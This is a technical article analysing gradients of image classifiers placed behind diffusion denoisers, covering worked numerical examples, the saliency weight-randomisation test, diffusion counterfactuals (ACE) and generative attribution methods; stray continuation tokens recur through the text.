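Suppose the off-the-shelf classifier gives the target class log-odds of 4u at a clean value u. It labels both clean values correctly, each with probability 0.982. The slope of its log-probability for the target class is 4/(1 + e^{4u}).

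At a noisy value of −3, the denoised value is −0.995. The ideal gradient is 1 + 0.995 = 1.995. The classifier's slope at −0.995 is 3.93 and the posterior variance is 1 − 0.995² = 0.0099, so the chained gradient is 3.93 × 0.0099 = 0.039. At a noisy value of 0, the denoised value is 0 and the posterior variance is 1. The ideal gradient is 1, and the chained gradient is 2.

The third column of the table below comes from averaging this classifier's probabilities over the two clean values, then differentiating the logarithm of the average. This separates the classifier's error from the error caused by using the average image.

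| Noisy value | Ideal gradient | Classifier's probabilities averaged | Chained gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.995 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| −2 | 1.964 | 0.964 | 0.277 |
| −1 | 1.762 | 1.523 | 1.604 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.238 | 0.233 | 0.076 |

At a noisy value of −3, much of the gradient's shortfall comes from the classifier. The true probability of the target is 0.0025, but the classifier gives the target a probability of 0.018 even for a clean image of −1. This error hides most of the change in the true probability as the noisy value moves. Using the average image then reduces the gradient by a further factor of six. At 0, nearly all the error comes from using the average image. The pipeline's probability of 0.5 is exactly right there, but its gradient is twice the ideal one, so accurate probabilities at individual noisy images do not guarantee accurate gradients.

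The chained gradient has the posterior variance as a factor, so it vanishes wherever the denoiser is confident in either class. The ideal gradient vanishes only when the noisy value clearly came from the target class, and it is close to its maximum of 2 when the value clearly came from the other class. This difference matters most for gradients towards a class that the image does not show, because the denoiser may give that class almost no probability, which leaves almost no chained gradient towards it.

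The chained gradient also depends on the classifier's slope, which the clean data do not determine. If the logit is ku, the chained gradient at a noisy value of 0 is k/2. Matching the ideal gradient there requires k = 2, but matching it at −3 requires k of about 202, which would make the gradient at 0 about 101. Every positive k labels the clean values perfectly, and the usual training loss keeps falling as k rises. The logit also doesn't have to be a straight line. No clean data lie between −1 and +1, so the classifier could be flat around 0, which would make the chained gradient there zero. The linear probability (1 + u)/2 gives the ideal gradient everywhere, but the clean data give no reason to choose it over the other curves.

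### The same picture at a different strength

In the previous section's case of two possible clean images, a dog a with probability q and a cat b with probability 1 − q, the ideal gradient for "dog" is

(1 − q)(a − b) / σ²

The chained gradient is this picture multiplied by the number q ∇ℓ(D(x̃)) · (a − b). In the one-pixel example, that number is 0.019 at a noisy value of −3. If the number is positive and each gradient is rescaled to fill the display range, the chained gradient and this picture would look identical. A clear picture of a dog is therefore not evidence that the chained gradient has the right size, or that the classifier's probabilities are close to ideal.

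With three possible images, the direction can be wrong too. Let the clean images be the points (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), all equally common, with only (1, 0) in the target class. A noisy image at the origin is equally far from all three, so each is equally probable and the denoised image is their average, (0, 1/3). The ideal gradient points from this average towards the target, along (1, −1/3). The posterior covariance is diagonal, with entries 2/3 and 2/9. A linear classifier with a gradient along (1, 1/2) can label all three clean images correctly, yet the chained gradient points along (2/3, 1/9). Its second component has the wrong sign, and the two gradients are 28 degrees apart.

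Averaging over noise draws does not remove this error. It combines results from many noisy copies of one input, but the classifier still receives an average image for each copy. The ideal classifier instead averages over the possible originals of a single noisy copy. Xiao and colleagues came closer to this by repeating many-step sampling and then taking a vote, because each run returns one possible original.

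### How large the gap gets

*Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) derives that the average of a smooth function exceeds its value at the average point by at most L/2 times the trace of the covariance, where L limits how fast the function's gradient can change. For an ideal denoiser, the trace of the posterior covariance is the expected squared error at that noisy image. So the gap in a smooth log-probability is small when the denoiser's expected error is small.

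The bound limits the error in the function's value, but the gradient may still be far off. In the one-pixel example, L is 4 and the posterior variance at −3 is 0.0099, so the error in the log-probability is at most 0.02. The gradient of the average log-probability there is 0.020, but the chained gradient is almost twice as large. Averaging log-probabilities also only approximates the ideal classifier, which averages probabilities.

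*VaLoP* (2026), on steering diffusion models with a reward function, writes both the exact gradient of the average reward and the denoiser Jacobian as posterior covariances. Comparing them shows that the one-point method misses the part of the reward that is nonlinear over the possible clean images. For a smooth reward, this part vanishes at low noise, as the range of possible images narrows. It can be large when the possible images form several separate groups, such as different classes. The smoothness condition matters for classification because a perfect classifier of −1 and +1 gives +1 a log-probability of minus infinity at −1, and the ideal gradient stays near 2 however certain the denoiser becomes that the original was −1.

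Strong guidance makes the approximation worse. *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (2026) multiplies the reward by a guidance strength and derives a lower bound on the one-point error that is proportional to that strength. Multiplying a classifier's logits by a constant has a similar effect, although it leaves every label unchanged.

In a test on a mixture of Gaussians, *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) found that one-step predictions of the clean point were accurate at low noise and "essentially random" at high noise. It attributes this to errors in the learned score. But the test compared predictions with the original points, and at high noise even an ideal denoiser would often miss these by a wide margin, because many original points could have produced the same noisy one.

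An inexact gradient can still be useful for optimization. The chained gradient is the exact gradient of the pipeline's own log-probability, so a small enough step along it raises that log-probability unless the gradient is zero. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* that, under standard smoothness assumptions, each step reduces the guidance loss by at least a fixed fraction. That fraction is proportional to the square of the smallest eigenvalue of the posterior covariance, which is close to zero for natural images, so the guarantee is weak. They also steered an ImageNet diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird" using a classifier trained on clean images. The classifier's loss fell to a low level even in a run that failed to produce the bird, so raising the pipeline's probability for a class evidently does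 not always make the image more likely to belong to it.

### Taking the difference directly

A class-conditional diffusion model can be used to compute the difference of scores without a separate classifier. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) used such differences as training targets to test whether perceptually aligned gradients make a classifier harder to attack, even when it has never been trained on adversarial examples.

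Their loss adds a second term to the usual classification loss, which penalises the angle between the classifier's input gradient for each class and a target gradient for that class. To make the targets, which they call score-based gradients, they added noise to each training image and subtracted the unconditional score from the class-conditional one. The classifier saw only clean images, so the method assumes that the log-probability of a class is about the same for a clean image and its noisy copy. Even if that were true, the gradients could differ. Ganz and colleagues chose medium noise levels because at high noise the target has little to do with the particular image, and at low noise the two scores are almost identical and their difference has no recognisable content.

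They tested the resulting classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. One attack can change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, and the other can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Training | Clean images | Length 0.5 | 8/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
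| Targets pointing to the class's mean image | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Score-based targets | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, length 0.5 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 per value | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

The score-based targets brought the classifier close to adversarial training against the first attack, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 15 percentage points. Much of the gain did not depend on diffusion models. Targets that pointed from each image towards the mean image of the class gave 47.3%, and the scores added another eight points. The robustness results show that the score-based gradients are useful training targets, but they do not measure how closely those gradients match the ideal gradient.

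The method did better in settings where adversarial training works poorly. On STL, which has 96-by-96-pixel images and only 5,000 for training, score-based targets gave 66.0% accuracy against attacks of length 0.5, compared with 46.3% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. For a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, score-based targets gave 61.0% and adversarial training gave 43.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method did slightly worse, with 29.3% compared with 30.5%. Ganz and colleagues also added the score-based targets to TRADES, an adversarial training method, which raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.7% against attacks of length 0.5 and from 43.5% to 45.8% against the attack it was trained to resist.

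A single network can also provide both the classifier and the two denoisers. In *Classification-Denoising Networks*, Thiry and Guth (2024) trained a network to model the joint log-probability of noisy images and labels. A forward pass gives the class probabilities, and a backward pass gives the scores, which Tweedie's formula turns into two denoised images, one computed with knowledge of the class and one without. By construction, the classifier's input gradient equals the difference between these images divided by σ², with no averaging gap. This gradient is ideal only if the network has learned the true probabilities.

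Thiry and Guth use this identity to reinterpret adversarial gradients, the input gradients that an attacker follows. Such a gradient consists of the details that the denoiser adds when it is given the class. A classifier resists attack when a false label changes the denoised image very little. For clean images, σ tends to zero, so dividing by σ² can turn a tiny difference between the denoised images into a large gradient. In one CIFAR-10 example, with noise of standard deviation 50 on the 0–255 scale, Thiry and Guth had to magnify the difference between the two denoised images 500 times to display it. Subtracting the outputs of two separately trained denoisers would be risky here, because their errors could easily exceed the difference.

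The joint network classified 96.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 96.5% for an ordinary ResNet-18. It was more robust to attack than the ResNet-18 but less robust than JEM, an earlier joint model. JEM took 36 hours to train, compared with 1.3 hours for the joint network, and classified 92.9% of clean images correctly.

A difference of scores is computed without the off-the-shelf classifier, so it provides no information about that classifier. The chained gradient depends on the off-the-shelf classifier but differs from the ideal gradient. A classifier trained on noisy images estimates p(y | x̃) directly, so its gradient would be ideal if training were perfect.

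### Corrections to the one-point approximation

The obvious correction is to draw several possible clean images, classify each one and average the probabilities, but drawing them is difficult. One method that needs little compute samples from an isotropic Gaussian centred on the denoised image. Shen and colleagues explain that this works in one dimension but fails for images because, in high dimensions, nearly all the samples lie in a thin spherical shell around the denoised image, and that shell may contain none of the possible clean images.

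In *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Gleich and Schmidler (2026) draw the clean images by running the diffusion model's many-step process from the noisy image. To save computation, they use many short runs with coarse steps and a few finer runs that correct their error. They illustrate the problem with eight clusters of points arranged in a ring. At high noise the average lies in the empty centre of the ring, and at moderate noise it can fall near a cluster of the wrong class. They also argue that with two symmetric classes, the one-point method exaggerates the probability of the more likely class. Their proof assumes that the class probability is concave over all possible clean images, which isn't true of an S-shaped curve, but the one-pixel example agrees with the result. At a noisy value of 1, averaging the classifier's probabilities gives 0.87,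 and the pipeline gives 0.95.

Their method corrects the probability but not its gradient. Differentiating through many random denoising steps would be unstable and use too much memory, so they generate several images in parallel and use the averaged probabilities to decide which to keep. On CIFAR-10, 95.6% of the images belonged to the requested class, compared with 77.1% for the best one-point method. On six ImageNet classes, the success rate rose from 20.2% to 58.3%, but each run of the new method generated four images and counted as a success if any of them was right. When the one-point method had the same computing time and could also keep its best image, it succeeded in 67.7% of runs, against 61.3% for the new method. The new method did better only on the tandem bicycle and, marginally, the hamster, the two classes where the one-point method succeeded least often. On ImageNet, the new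 method also still used one-point gradients to steer the images between selections.

Other corrections change the guidance itself. *Stein Diffusion Guidance* (2025) adjusts the biased one-point posterior during sampling without training another network. Tests on molecules and images support the method, but it takes longer to run and may become less stable in high dimensions. *On the Guidance of Flow Matching* (2025) derives sampled, approximate and learned forms of guidance for flow-matching models within one framework.

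*VaLoP* traces the errors in a learned correction to its training data. A network trained on noisy dataset images learns the reward averaged over dataset images, which may differ from those the diffusion model generates. A network trained on the reward gradient at the end of single sampling runs learns from one possible clean image at a time. Like the one-point error, both errors vanish at low noise and grow as more clean images become possible.

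For linear measurements, such as a blurred photograph, *Exact Posterior Score Estimation for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) shows that the exact gradient is again a scaled difference between two denoised images. The first comes from applying a denoiser that can handle noise whose strength varies with direction to a new input that combines the noisy image with the measurement. One-point methods apply only the ordinary denoiser, and only to the original noisy image. The result does not carry over to classifiers, because a class label is not a linear measurement of the pixels and cannot be combined with the noisy image in this way.

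## Do the gradients look like the object, and is that the classifier's doing or the denoiser's?

The evidence that chained gradients look like objects comes mainly from a few pictures. In their main example, Sastry and colleagues added noise to an ImageNet photograph up to timestep 300 of a schedule that ends at 999, which leaves some of the photograph's features intact. They denoised the result in one pass and backpropagated the classifier's log-probability for the class to the noisy image. When they displayed this gradient as an image, they saw the same perceptual alignment that others had found in robust classifiers.

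They found that the gradient looks like the object only after it is multiplied by the denoiser Jacobian. One of their figures shows a gradient before and after this multiplication, with the same classifier, noisy image and denoised image. Only the Jacobian can account for the difference, so the likeness in these images comes from the denoiser. The figure does not show how much would change with a different classifier.

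### Limits of the pictures

Sastry and colleagues judged by eye how closely the gradients resemble the object, using a small number of images. They report no numerical score for alignment and no test of whether independent viewers could name the object in a gradient.

They also edited the gradients for display, first rescaling each one so that its smallest value became the darkest and its largest the brightest, then raising the contrast to the maximum. Where they compare two classifiers, they edit both gradients the same way and print the versions without added contrast in an appendix, so the comparison is fair. But the rescaling hides the gradient's size and removes the fixed shade for zero, which makes it hard to tell positive values from negative ones.

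The classifier in the main example had already been trained on denoised images. Sastry and colleagues took a vision transformer with 800 epochs of ordinary training at lower resolution and finetuned it for 20 epochs, with half of the loss coming from one-shot denoised images at noise levels from the whole schedule. The figure that shows a gradient before and after multiplication uses a different kind of classifier, which was trained on noisy and denoised images and takes both as input together. None of the paper's gradient figures shows an unmodified off-the-shelf classifier behind the denoiser, although Sastry and colleagues extend their claim to the system of Carlini and colleagues, which uses one.

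Finetuning could affect the gradient because it changes how a classifier responds to denoised images. Sastry and colleagues measured the average uncertainty of predictions as the noise increased. The finetuned classifiers became less confident as the denoised images lost detail. The classifiers that were not finetuned did not give all classes equal probability even at timestep 999, where the denoised image contains no information about the original's class.

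Even so, an untouched classifier would probably give image-like gradients too, because the denoiser's Jacobian at a given noisy image doesn't depend on which classifier follows it. For the same reason, a bad classifier might also give them.

### The patterns inside the Jacobian

Sastry and colleagues also examined the Jacobian directly. For a CIFAR-10 image it is a 3072 by 3072 matrix, small enough to compute in full. They did this for several images and applied a singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

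J = Σ s_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each u_k and v_k is a pattern of pixel values with length 1, and the singular value s_k is a number that is zero or positive. Putting this sum into the formula for the chained gradient gives

Jᵀ∇ℓ = Σ s_k (u_k · ∇ℓ) v_k

The chained gradient is therefore a mixture of the patterns v_k. The classifier affects this mixture only through the overlap between its own gradient and each u_k. For an ideal denoiser, whose Jacobian is a posterior covariance divided by the noise variance, u_k and v_k are the same pattern and s_k is its eigenvalue. This holds only approximately for a trained denoiser, so Sastry and colleagues displayed both sets and found the leading patterns perceptually aligned.

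The table gives the singular values they report for some of these patterns, averaged over the images and numbered from zero.

| Pattern | 0 | 10 | 35 | 75 | 130 | 200 | 385 | 775 | 1505 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average singular value | 2.40 | 1.11 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The denoiser more than doubles the first pattern and nearly removes most of the others. This fits the prediction that a good denoiser is locally close to a projection onto relatively few directions. The exact values depend on the noise level, which Sastry and colleagues do not give for this experiment.

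### Could a random gradient look like the object?

If the classifier's gradient were pure noise, made up of 3,072 independent random values, multiplying it by the Jacobian would remove about 97% of its squared length, according to a rough estimate that interpolates between the published singular values. The first 200 patterns, about 7% of them all, would account for more than 95% of what remains. A gradient with no information about any class would therefore come out as a mixture of image-like patterns.

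This is a serious objection to reading the pictures as evidence about the classifier. In the earlier example, where the only possible originals were a dog and a cat, a random classifier gave a clear picture of the difference between them. Real posteriors contain many more possibilities, and a random mixture of many patterns might look like texture or a tangle of outlines instead of a recognisable animal. But if most of the uncertainty is about the animal's outline, the mixture would be strongest there, and a viewer might well name the animal. We can't tell from the published pictures which of these happens, because Sastry and colleagues did not show static passed through the same Jacobian.

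### The weight-randomisation test

Saliency maps mark the pixels that matter most to a classifier's prediction, and research on them already has a test for this problem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in stages, from the output layer down to the input, and recomputed the map after each stage. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially. A second version compares maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, which can memorise its training set but does no better than chance on new images.

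Ordinary input gradients passed both tests. They changed substantially when the researchers randomised the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, or trained smaller digit and clothing classifiers on shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map even with random weights. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no classifier.

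Some results depended on whether the comparison between maps included the signs of their values. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a blank image and multiply the result by the change in each pixel. The resulting map still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation. It remained similar to the original when signs were ignored, but with signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The bird's shape came from the input image, since the method multiplies by it. The chained gradient carries a similar risk because it is multiplied by a matrix that depends on the image.

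For a chained gradient, the test would go as follows:

1. Choose a noisy image and a class, and compute the chained gradient.
2. Randomise the classifier's weights in stages, leave the denoiser and the noisy image unchanged, and recompute the gradient each time.
3. Compare the results with the original, once with signs and once without.
4. Repeat the comparison with static in place of the classifier's gradient.

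The last step separates structure that comes from the denoiser from structure that comes from the classifier's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a random convolutional network with a single layer and showed that its gradient traces the edges in the image. So if the gradient still looks like the object when the classifier is randomised, some of that likeness could come from the architecture.

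If the classifier's gradient is static, the typical size of the chained gradient at pixel value i is the Euclidean norm of column i of J. These sizes depend only on the denoiser, so gradients from different random classifiers should be large in the same places. Their signs should be unrelated on average, but individual pairs can match by chance. Two random vectors with 3,072 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. After multiplication by a Jacobian with the singular values above, the typical magnitude rises to a little over 0.1, because a few dozen patterns dominate both results. A weak correlation between the original gradient and the randomised one would therefore not show that the classifier's learning had survived.

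Nobody appears to have published results of this test on chained gradients. It would be easy to run, since it needs only a pretrained classifier and a pretrained diffusion model.

Passing the randomisation test would show only that the map depends on the weights, and such a map can still highlight the wrong regions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should satisfy. Researchers sometimes infer more from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, treats low similarity after randomisation as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

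### What the classifier still determines

The classifier still matters despite this objection. In the CIFAR-10 analysis, about 75 patterns have a singular value above 0.5. The denoiser supplies these patterns, and the classifier's gradient determines the amount and sign of each, so a classifier that responds to ears gives a different mixture from one that responds to grass.

The diffusion model is unconditional, so differences between the gradients for different classes also come only from the classifier. One could check for these differences by computing the gradients for several classes on a single noisy image and displaying them with the same scaling. The figures in the DiffAug paper do not include this comparison. If all the gradients look like the dog in the photograph, the likeness mostly reflects the image and the denoiser. But if the gradient for "cat" shows changes that would make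 the animal more like a cat, the classifier has contributed something specific to that class.

A viewer can easily miss that a gradient's signs are wrong. Reversing every sign turns the displayed gradient into its photographic negative, with the same outlines. Most people would still recognise the dog, but a step along this gradient would make "dog" less probable. To avoid relying on appearance, one can move the image a short way along the chained gradient and check whether the class becomes more probable under a separately trained classifier.

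### Natural, correct or faithful

"Perceptually aligned" can refer to three properties of a gradient. The gradient may look natural, with smooth regions and clean outlines instead of static. It may show features of the class whose log-probability it increases. Or it may be faithful, which *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) defines as highlighting the features the model uses for its decision. The DiffAug pictures are direct evidence only for the first property and, as the DiffAug paper interprets them, for the second.

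The third can fail while the others hold. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise dogs partly from a faint watermark on its training photographs. Its gradient is 10 along the watermark pattern and 1 along a pattern that lengthens the snout. The diffusion model learned from other photographs and removes watermarks, so its Jacobian has an eigenvalue of 0.01 for the watermark and 0.9 for the snout. The chained gradient is then 0.1 along the watermark and 0.9 along the snout. A viewer would see a natural-looking snout and conclude that the classifier recognises dogs by their anatomy, although it is ten times as sensitive to the watermark.

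The chained gradient in this example is still correct for the pipeline, in which the watermark barely reaches the classifier. It is exactly faithful to the local sensitivity of the denoiser and classifier together, but it can seriously misrepresent the classifier alone, which is often what people want to understand.

A similar distinction applies to SmoothGrad, a method that averages a classifier's gradient over noisy copies of an image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, which averages the original model's outputs over the noise. Averaging absolute values does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. The same holds for the chained gradient, so a picture of its average absolute values may look cleaner but is no longer a gradient.

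Denoising also changes the image at which the classifier's gradient is evaluated, which can alter an explanation even before the Jacobian is applied. *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography* (2026) compares saliency maps for mammograms before and after reconstruction by different generative models. Autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, left the classifier's performance almost unchanged, but the saliency maps before and after had a structural similarity of only 0.59 to 0.76, where 1 means identical. A reconstructed image can therefore receive the same label as the original for different reasons. After diffusion reconstruction, the maps were substantially less similar, and the classifier's decisions also got worse.

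The denoiser's Jacobian can spread a response to one pixel over a whole outline. A complete object in the gradient may therefore reflect what the diffusion model has learned about objects, while the classifier responds to a single part. An early version of the DiffAug paper suggested that better-looking gradients tend to indicate better generalisation, because the system learns to identify an object as a whole, but the gradient images are not enough to show this.

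### Counterfactual images as a test

A counterfactual image is an image that has been edited, ideally as little as possible, to change its label. It explains a decision by showing what would have to be different. Counterfactual images are a better test than gradient pictures because one can check whether the classifier labels the edited image differently.

Following an ordinary classifier's gradient usually produces an adversarial example, with no visible edit. Earlier researchers obtained visible edits by using a robust classifier. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, instead kept the ordinary classifier and passed the attack through a diffusion model. Their method, ACE, works in four steps:

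1. Add a little noise to the current image and remove it with the diffusion model.
2. Compute the classifier's loss for the target class on the denoised image, plus a penalty for the distance between the current image and the original.
3. Backpropagate through the classifier and the diffusion model, adjust the current image, and repeat these steps 50 times.
4. Find the regions where the result differs most from the original, and use the diffusion model to blend them into the unchanged remainder.

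The gradient in step 3 is related to the chained gradient, but it passes through several denoising steps instead of one. Jeanneret and colleagues used five steps, so the classifier's gradient passes through five Jacobians in turn. They shortened the full schedules to 50 steps for ordinary face images, 25 for higher-resolution faces and 100 for traffic scenes. For the ordinary faces, the noise reaches only about a tenth of the way along the schedule, compared with nearly a third in the DiffAug pictures. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) describes the diffusion model's role in ACE as filtering out high-frequency and unnatural artefacts.

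On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the classifier gave the target label to 99.86% of the images edited to change whether a person was smiling and 99.35% of those edited to change apparent age. On traffic scenes, where the labels were "forward" and "slow down", it did so for at least 99.9% of the edited images.

The images also looked fairly realistic as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images. A lower score means the sets are more alike. For smiles, ACE scored 1.27, compared with 3.17 for DiME, an earlier diffusion method from the same researchers. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that this test favors any method that leaves most pixels unchanged, because it compares the edited images with their own originals. When they compared the edited images with different photographs instead, the gap narrowed, with ACE scoring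 3.97 and DiME 4.89.

The experiments on ImageNet, which was harder, used a ResNet-50, three pairs of similar animals, and two penalties for distance from the original. The ℓ1 penalty adds up the absolute changes and favours small local edits, while the ℓ2 penalty is based on squared changes and allows broader ones.

| Pair of classes | Label changed, ℓ1 | Label changed, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 47% | 81% |
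| Cheetah and cougar | 77% | 95% |
| Egyptian cat and Persian cat | 85% | 97% |

Jeanneret and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the classifier's use of many cues, including the background. The edits also reflect more than the classifier. Both columns used the same network, but a different penalty changed the kind of edit and the success rate.

### Which changes came from the classifier?

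The clearest evidence about faithfulness in this work comes from two experiments with real photographs. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many edits from "young" to "old" added a frown, so they photographed a person before and after frowning in the same setting. The classifier's label changed from young to old. Other edits suggested that the classifier associated high cheekbones and red cheeks with smiling. It did label an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up increased its confidence.

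No diffusion model edited these photographs, so the results show that the edits had revealed something about the classifier itself. The cheekbone result is particularly useful because it exposes a mistake that a method that drew only a typical smile would have hidden. But the researchers picked these two hypotheses after looking through the edits and used very few photographs, so the results don't show how often such hypotheses are correct.

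In the same paper, the denoising, rather than the classifier, sometimes altered a person's hair when the target was the smile. Jeanneret and colleagues added the final blending step to undo this. They measured the effect of each stage on the smile edits by using a separate network to count how many facial attributes had changed.

| Stage | Target label | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|
| Image after the attack | 99.82% | 3.48 |
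| Denoised again with the shortened schedule | 99.97% | 3.43 |
| Denoised again with the full schedule | 93.37% | 3.16 |
| Final image after blending | 99.86% | 2.94 |

The attack used the shortened schedule. When Jeanneret and colleagues denoised its results with the full schedule instead, the success rate fell by more than six percentage points for both smiles and age. Some of the edits therefore worked only with the denoising procedure that produced them, which means the explanation was partly about that procedure.

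The blending step also cut the number of changed attributes by about half an attribute without reducing the success rate, so at least some of the earlier changes weren't needed to change the label. A chained gradient has no such step, so natural-looking side effects remain in the picture along with the changes that are needed.

The random noise adds a further difficulty because different draws gave different edits for the same image and classifier. Jeanneret and colleagues present this variation as a useful source of diverse explanations. A feature that recurs across draws, whether in edits or gradient pictures, is better evidence about the classifier than one that appears in a single draw.

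### Do diffusion models make attributions more faithful?

Attribution methods divide a classifier's score among the pixels. Several recent ones use diffusion models, in the hope that more natural images will give more faithful explanations. Most build on integrated gradients, a method that normally follows a straight line from a black image to the input. A black starting point gives no credit to black pixels, however important they are, and the images along the line are unnaturally dark. The newer methods start from noise and follow a curved path of images made by a generative model.

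Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, found that the generative model was not responsible for the improvement. They tested two generative models with three datasets and two kinds of classifier, changing one part of the method at a time. Replacing each curved path with a straight line between the same endpoints preserved or improved the quality of the attributions. Each input had its own noise image as a starting point, so they also shuffled these images among the inputs. This consistently improved results on a deletion test, which removes pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how quickly the class score falls.

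They then removed the generative model. A straight line from one random noise image matched or outperformed both generative versions in all six combinations of dataset and classifier. Averaging over several noise images worked better still, ranking first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures and second on the other two. The main benefit had come from replacing the black image with noise.

Part of the explanation is that, with fixed endpoints, integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the classifier's scores at the two ends, so changing the path can only move credit from some pixels to others. Changing the path has no effect if each pixel contributes to the score independently. A curved path can also give credit to a pixel whose value is the same at both ends, because the value may change along the way.

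Kavak and Wachinger also found problems in individual methods. DiffIG trains its diffusion guidance on the same insertion and deletion measure used to evaluate it. In its own experiments, DiffIG kept 96% to 99% of its best score with this guidance turned off. DDPath averages gradients along a diffusion path without weighting them by the distance travelled at each step, so its attributions no longer add up to the change in the classifier's score.

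These methods use the diffusion model to choose the images at which to evaluate the classifier's ordinary gradient. They do not multiply that gradient by the denoiser Jacobian, so their results do not directly test chained gradients. But the results undermine the assumption that an explanation becomes more faithful when a generative model makes it look more natural. They also suggest a control, which is to blur the classifier's gradient at the denoised image with a simple filter that removes as much fine detail as the Jacobian does, then compare it with the chained gradient on a deletion test. If the blurred gradient did as well, the diffusion model would have made the gradient look better without improving the explanation. The test would have to use the off-the-shelf classifier directly, because in the full pipeline the denoiser could fill in the deleted pixels before the classifier received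 the image.

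## How do they compare with the gradients of classifiers trained on noisy images?

A noise-trained classifier learns to label images with added Gaussian noise, and it usually receives the noise level as a second input. It needs no denoiser, and with perfect training its gradient would be ideal. Researchers found recognisable objects in the gradients of such classifiers several years before anyone reported them for diffusion-denoised classifiers, so at least some of the gradients' resemblance to objects can arise without a diffusion model.

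### What noise changes in a gradient

Suppose two equally common classes differ in two patterns. Along a visible pattern, such as snout length, the class averages are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1. Along a faint pattern, the averages are only 0.1 apart, but the standard deviation is 0.01, so this pattern identifies the class almost perfectly. If the variation is Gaussian, the best classifier's log-odds have a constant slope along each pattern, equal to the distance between the averages divided by the variance. On clean images, the slope is 2 along the visible pattern and 1,000 along the faint one, so a picture of the gradient would show almost only the faint pattern.

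Noise at σ = 0.5 adds 0.25 to both variances. The best slopes for noisy images are therefore 2/1.25 = 1.6 for the snout and 0.1/0.2501 ≈ 0.4 for the other feature, so the snout dominates the gradient.

A denoiser has a similar effect on the clean-image classifier. At a noisy image halfway between the class averages, the ideal denoiser's Jacobian has 0.96 and 0.0104 on the diagonal and 0.04 off it. The off-diagonal entries link the two patterns, because lengthening the snout in the noisy image makes the long-snouted class more probable, which also moves the faint pattern in the denoised image towards that class.

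| Classifier | Slope along the snout | Slope along the faint pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean images | 2 | 1,000 |
| Best for noisy images | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Best for clean images, behind the denoiser | 41.9 | 10.5 |
| Uses only the faint pattern, behind the denoiser | 40 | 10.4 |

In this Gaussian case, applying the best clean-image classifier to the denoiser's output gives a gradient that points in the same direction as the best noisy-image classifier's but is 26 times as long. The two gradients would look identical after being rescaled for display.

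The classifier in the last row ignores the snout, but the snout still dominates its gradient because the denoiser puts it there. Training on noisy images would discourage such a classifier, because it would label only 54% of them correctly, compared with 82% for one that uses both patterns. A recognisable object in a noise-trained classifier's gradient is therefore better evidence that the classifier itself uses the object's visible features.

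### Averaging over noise limits the slope

Shen and colleagues give a more general reason why noise should make gradients smoother. Let h be any function of an image whose absolute value never exceeds C, and let ĥ(x) = E[h(x + σε)] be its average over Gaussian noise, where ε has standard deviation 1. In their Proposition 3.2, they prove that ĥ is Lipschitz with constant

C √(2/(πσ²)) ≈ 0.8 C/σ

so moving the image by a distance d changes ĥ by at most 0.8 Cd/σ. This holds even if h has sudden jumps. The proof, which adapts one that Salman and colleagues published in 2019, has three steps:

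1. Write ĥ(x) as an integral of h(z) multiplied by a Gaussian density centred on x. Only the density depends on x, so h itself needs no derivative. Differentiating gives ∇ĥ(x) = E[h(x + σε) ε]/σ.
2. The slope in a direction u of length 1 is E[h(x + σε) (u · ε)]/σ. Since h stays between −C and C, this is at most C E|u · ε|/σ.
3. The number u · ε follows a standard normal distribution, however many pixels the image has, and its average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8.

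For example, suppose a one-pixel classifier's probability jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, where its slope is infinite. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ turns the jump into the S-shaped curve Φ(x/σ), whose slope never exceeds 0.4/σ.

Shen and colleagues also bound how fast the gradient can change. They give the constant as 2C/σ, but the integral in their proof equals 2C/σ², a weaker bound when σ is below 1.

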